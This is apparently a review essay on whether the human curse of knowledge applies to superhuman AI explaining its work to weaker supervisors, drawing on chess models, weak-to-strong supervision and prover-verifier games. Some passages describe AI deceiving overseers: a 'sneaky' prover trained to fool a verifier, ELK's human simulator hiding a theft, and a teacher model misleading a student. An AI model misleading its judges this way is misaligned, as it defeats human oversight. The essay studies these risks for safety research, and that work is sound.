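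One remedy is to remove knowledge from the model. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) retrained a small model, Mistral-7B, to favor plausible wrong answers to questions about Python programming. Its accuracy on related test questions fell from about 85 percent to below 50 percent as they removed more knowledge, and further teaching restored only part of the loss. Their question set contained no answers from real students, so the model may answer wrongly as often as a beginner without making the same mistakes.

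The other remedy gives the model evidence of how particular students behave. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators first on the records of many students and then on those of one person. In chess, the simulators predicted 51 percent of the player's moves, while GPT-5.4, which was only instructed to play the part, predicted 23 percent. Yang and colleagues didn't try to erase any chess knowledge, although training on weaker players' moves might suppress some of it. Their result supports the idea that prompted models mainly lack information about how people go wrong. Tullis and Feder reached the same conclusion about human experts. Maia2, an older program trained on human games, came much closer to the simulators, predicting 45 percent of the moves, but it can't take advice in words as they can.

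### Explaining things to laypeople

To show a curse of knowledge in explanations, researchers would have to ask the explainer how well readers will understand and then test the readers, much as Keysar and Henly did with speakers. The studies below measure how good the explanations were but not how well the explainers expected readers to understand them, so none can show a curse.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers who built systems to explain automated decisions were building them for themselves rather than for the intended users. They based this claim about human designers on a light survey of the literature.

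In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) had 194 graduate students, most with some experience in software or data science, write explanations for a device that screens for diabetic eye disease. The explanations were meant for nurses and patients, but the researchers judged that 88 percent would probably make no sense to someone without expertise in machine learning. Many used terms such as "confusion matrix" or highlighted parts of an eye scan without explaining what the highlights meant. Grading students on whether they followed a policy that required plain language barely helped.

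No nurses or patients rated these explanations, and the researchers admit they may be harsher critics than ordinary users. The results fit Miller and colleagues' charge, but they don't fit the curse of knowledge especially well. Many participants acknowledged they didn't know how to write accessibly, whereas someone under the curse would think the explanation was already clear. One participant complained that engineers should spend their time on working systems instead of documentation. A lack of skill and interest may explain much of the problem.

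Language models make different mistakes than these developers do. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Human raters then guessed the intended level of each answer. They were right for about 50 percent of GPT-4's answers and 79 percent of the answers the researchers had collected from websites. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

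Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to be at high school level, whoever they were for, whereas the curse of knowledge should have made them too difficult. In a second experiment, adults with different levels of education said whether an answer taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. GPT-4 often succeeded with the least educated readers and did worst with the most educated. Among readers with graduate degrees in physics, only 19 percent of the questions had a graduate-level answer that met this standard. GPT-4 seems to have been writing for an average reader, which is a failure to adapt but not a curse of knowledge. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the readers reported what they had learned without taking a test.

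In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how well fifty laypeople understood summaries of health research. Experts wrote some of the summaries in a fixed form, and a language model adapted others to the reader through interaction. Readers understood more with the model's help and rated its summaries higher. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the author from that of the interaction, because readers can't ask a fixed text to clarify anything. Adapting the summaries also increased the risk of false statements and of reinforcing readers' existing beliefs.

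## Does the finding carry over to supervising superhuman AI?

A layperson who can't follow a health summary can usually ask a doctor, but someone supervising an AI system that outperforms every human expert has no such expert to ask and may have to rely on the system's own explanation of its work. If the curse of knowledge made such explanations systematically poor, supervisors could approve work they shouldn't.

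### Two approaches to supervision

*Scalable oversight* methods help a weaker judge evaluate the work of a more capable AI system. In debate, for example, two strong models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. Other methods have a model criticize its own work, or train it to write solutions a weaker checker can follow.

*Weak-to-strong supervision* accepts that the judge will make mistakes. It trains a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor, in the hope that the model will end up better than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small language models in place of human supervisors. They measured the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

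PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 72 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR would be 0 if the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

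GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on 22 language tasks. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Of the three kinds of task tested, this one is the closest to the supervision of real chatbots.

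### The argument for a superhuman curse

Research on supervising AI seldom mentions the curse of knowledge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, find little empirical work on any cognitive bias in scalable oversight. The two biases they single out are automation bias (trusting a machine's answers too readily) and confirmation bias, and both affect the judge rather than the AI system. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) treats the curse as a risk in teaching, and a forum post, *Curse of knowledge and naive realism bias in evaluating AGI*, applies it to human experts who assess AI. Neither concerns an AI system that explains its work to a supervisor. The link is mostly an analogy, and the argument behind it would run roughly like this:

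1. People who know more mispredict what people who know less will think.
2. The error persists as the gap between them grows.
3. Trained models make the same error as people.
4. Therefore, superhuman AI systems will explain their work badly to human judges.

### Same facts, different conclusions

The 1989 experiment supports the first premise, but only for gaps in information. A superhuman system and its judge would also differ in capability, and the 1989 formula can't measure any bias that difference might cause. The formula calculates the bias weight w by dividing by the distance between the informed and uninformed forecasts. If the system and the judge have the same facts, that distance is zero and w is undefined. The model assumes that a judge who has all the facts has already drawn every conclusion from them, so the system would have nothing to explain.

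Real judges often have every fact and still miss the conclusion, just as a beginner at chess can miss a forced checkmate that is on the board. The formula could still work if the beginner's actual judgment replaced the uninformed forecast. But a strong player who doesn't know how beginners go wrong might underestimate them as easily as overestimate them. The first premise may well hold across a capability gap too, but the 1989 result doesn't establish that.

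Much of the evidence on debate has the same limitation. In one well-known test, two people debated questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, and 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser instead. In the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase calls such tasks "information-asymmetric" and suggests further research on tasks where the judge has as much evidence as the debaters.

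### Chess programs and weaker players

Chess has had superhuman programs for about twenty years, and huge numbers of games by players at every level have been recorded. Researchers can therefore use chess to test whether a wider gap in skill makes weaker players harder to predict.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish, each searching to a different depth, chose the same moves as human players. The strongest versions matched best for players at almost every level. If a wider gap in skill made prediction worse, the shallow versions should have matched weak players best.

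This counts against the second premise, but Stockfish wasn't designed to predict people's moves. The researchers treated the move it rated best as its prediction, which in the 1989 model means they set w to 1 by design. The more useful finding is that weakening the program didn't make it play more like a human, apparently because a shallow search makes different mistakes from the ones people make.

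McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained a neural network, Maia, on human games to predict the human move. They built nine versions, each for a different skill level, and each was most accurate near the level it had trained on. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) points out that Maia matches more than half of human moves, although a player has over 30 to choose from on average. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which the original Maia matched 51.6 percent of moves and its successor, Maia-3, matched 57.1 percent. No program could reach 100 percent, because equally rated players often choose different moves in the same position.

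Monroe and colleagues also used the design of Maia-3 in Leela Chess Zero, a program built to win. Leela gained over 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. So the same kind of network can learn to play like an amateur or better than any human, depending on its training. But these are separate networks, so Maia-3 doesn't show that a superhuman player can predict a beginner.

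In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single chess network that takes the player's rating as an input. They picked positions where it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers reading the network's internal state detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96 percent accuracy on average, and this accuracy was almost the same across ratings. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

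Maia-2 can evidently predict a weak player's blunder without losing its chess knowledge. This weakens Yuan and colleagues' argument that a model can't imitate a beginner properly because it can't "unknow" things. But retraining may have taught the final layer something new. Maia-2 also imitates human players even at its highest setting, so the gap here is between weaker and stronger humans.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

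A system that predicts a beginner's moves may still be unable to teach the beginner. The best test of teaching in chess uses AlphaZero, a superhuman program that learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal representations for ideas that were new to human chess. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they kept only ideas that could help another AI program play better. They taught these ideas to four grandmasters, who studied example positions and improved.

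At least the best human players can therefore learn some superhuman knowledge. But AlphaZero didn't explain its ideas; the researchers found them and chose the examples. They also discarded ideas that failed the teaching test, so their result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge a grandmaster couldn't learn. Some of it may be hard to put in human terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers.

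### Learning from a weaker judge

The third premise treats trained models like people, but a model can get far more feedback from its audience than any teacher or writer does. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such feedback to train a language model to write solutions that a weaker model could check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*).

The strong model, called the prover, solves grade-school math problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. Without the sneaky role, the verifier would get little practice at rejecting persuasive but wrong solutions. Kirchner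 and colleagues note that their prover has no private information, so the gap between the models is only in capability.

The researchers also tested the solutions on people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. With the game, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the model's first attempts, and far more of them were correct. The game failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became good at math, but people found its solutions hard to check.

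This experiment suggests that superhuman systems may explain things badly for a simpler reason than the curse of knowledge. The model trained only on correct answers gave unreadable explanations because its training didn't reward clarity, which could happen even without a mistaken view of its readers. The remedy is also different, since training can reward clarity directly, whereas warnings and rewards have done little to reduce the curse in people.

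Training for clarity made the prover less accurate: it solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by dividing the work between a solver and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easier to check. The translated solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0 percent, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3 percent. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and no human judges, so it is unclear how much the translations would help people.

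The third premise is therefore too broad. The role-playing and tutoring studies found that some models show knowledge they are supposed to lack, though more capable models generally did so less. Training can reduce the problem, at least where someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, which supervisors of superhuman systems often won't have.

### Where a curse would help

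In weak-to-strong supervision, the student fails when it copies its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. A strong model that was bad at imitating weaker ones would avoid copying them. PGR has the same form as the bias weight w, since both measure how far a result has moved from the weaker party's level toward the stronger party's. However, a value of 1 means complete success for PGR but complete failure to predict a novice for w.

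Larger students copied their supervisors less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues also got better results by rewarding students for keeping to their own confident answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. They warn that the experiment may make the method look better than it is. Their students had no special training in imitating small models, whereas a future model trained on human text may predict its human supervisors very well. It might then give the answers those supervisors would give.

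A student that ignores its supervisor can also make mistakes of its own. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues study cases where the strong model is confidently wrong about something the weak model is unsure of.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate a related danger by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its owners train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator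 reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

The human simulator is dangerous only if it predicts human beliefs well while the system has information that contradicts them. The curse of knowledge would make its predictions worse. Suppose that a person watching the video would be 95 percent sure the diamond is safe, and the system is certain it is gone. A simulator with a bias weight of 0.6 would report a 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 95 = 38 percent chance that it is safe, which should alarm the owners. Relying on this error would be unwise, because training on labels from people who had been fooled would favor a more accurate simulator. But the example shows a tradeoff, since a system that predicts its judges better will tend to explain things to them better but can also mislead them more easily.

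The abstract of *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, reprinted in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), describes an experiment in which one language model taught another. The teacher's explanations were more useful when it had a model of its particular student, and deliberately misleading explanations could lower the student's performance to chance.

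### When the judge can't check the work

Even a perfect explainer might not help a judge who can follow each step of an argument but can't tell whether the whole is sound. Kirchner and colleagues' game became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. They suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

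People have trouble checking AI answers too. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. After researching the questions online, participants were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. In an earlier experiment, people who could chat with a language model got 69 percent of questions right, while the model alone got 75 percent. These people may have lacked the expertise to know when to disagree, which clearer explanations of wrong answers wouldn't have given them.

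In mathematics, people can check work before they understand it. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis. Anthropic's algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). As n grows, the ratio of that exponent to n falls toward zero, so no fixed c works.

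In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described how OpenAI's disproof came with a proof that the program Lean had checked, and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Lean checks every logical step mechanically, however well or badly the proof is explained, so mathematicians could trust the result before they understood it.

Researchers soon understood it well enough to build on it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, worked out how a weaker hypothesis could rescue results that had relied on the original. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type save no time on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, and derives a consequence that neither disproof had stated. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) extends the speedup to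 a different problem, sorting the points of a network into clusters. Other AI systems may have helped with some of this work, so it isn't a clean test of what people can learn unaided.

Lean can check a proof only if someone has stated the claim precisely. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of code, where the supervisor wants to know whether the code does what the user intended. Nobody knows how to state that as a theorem, so the supervisor would still depend partly on explanations.
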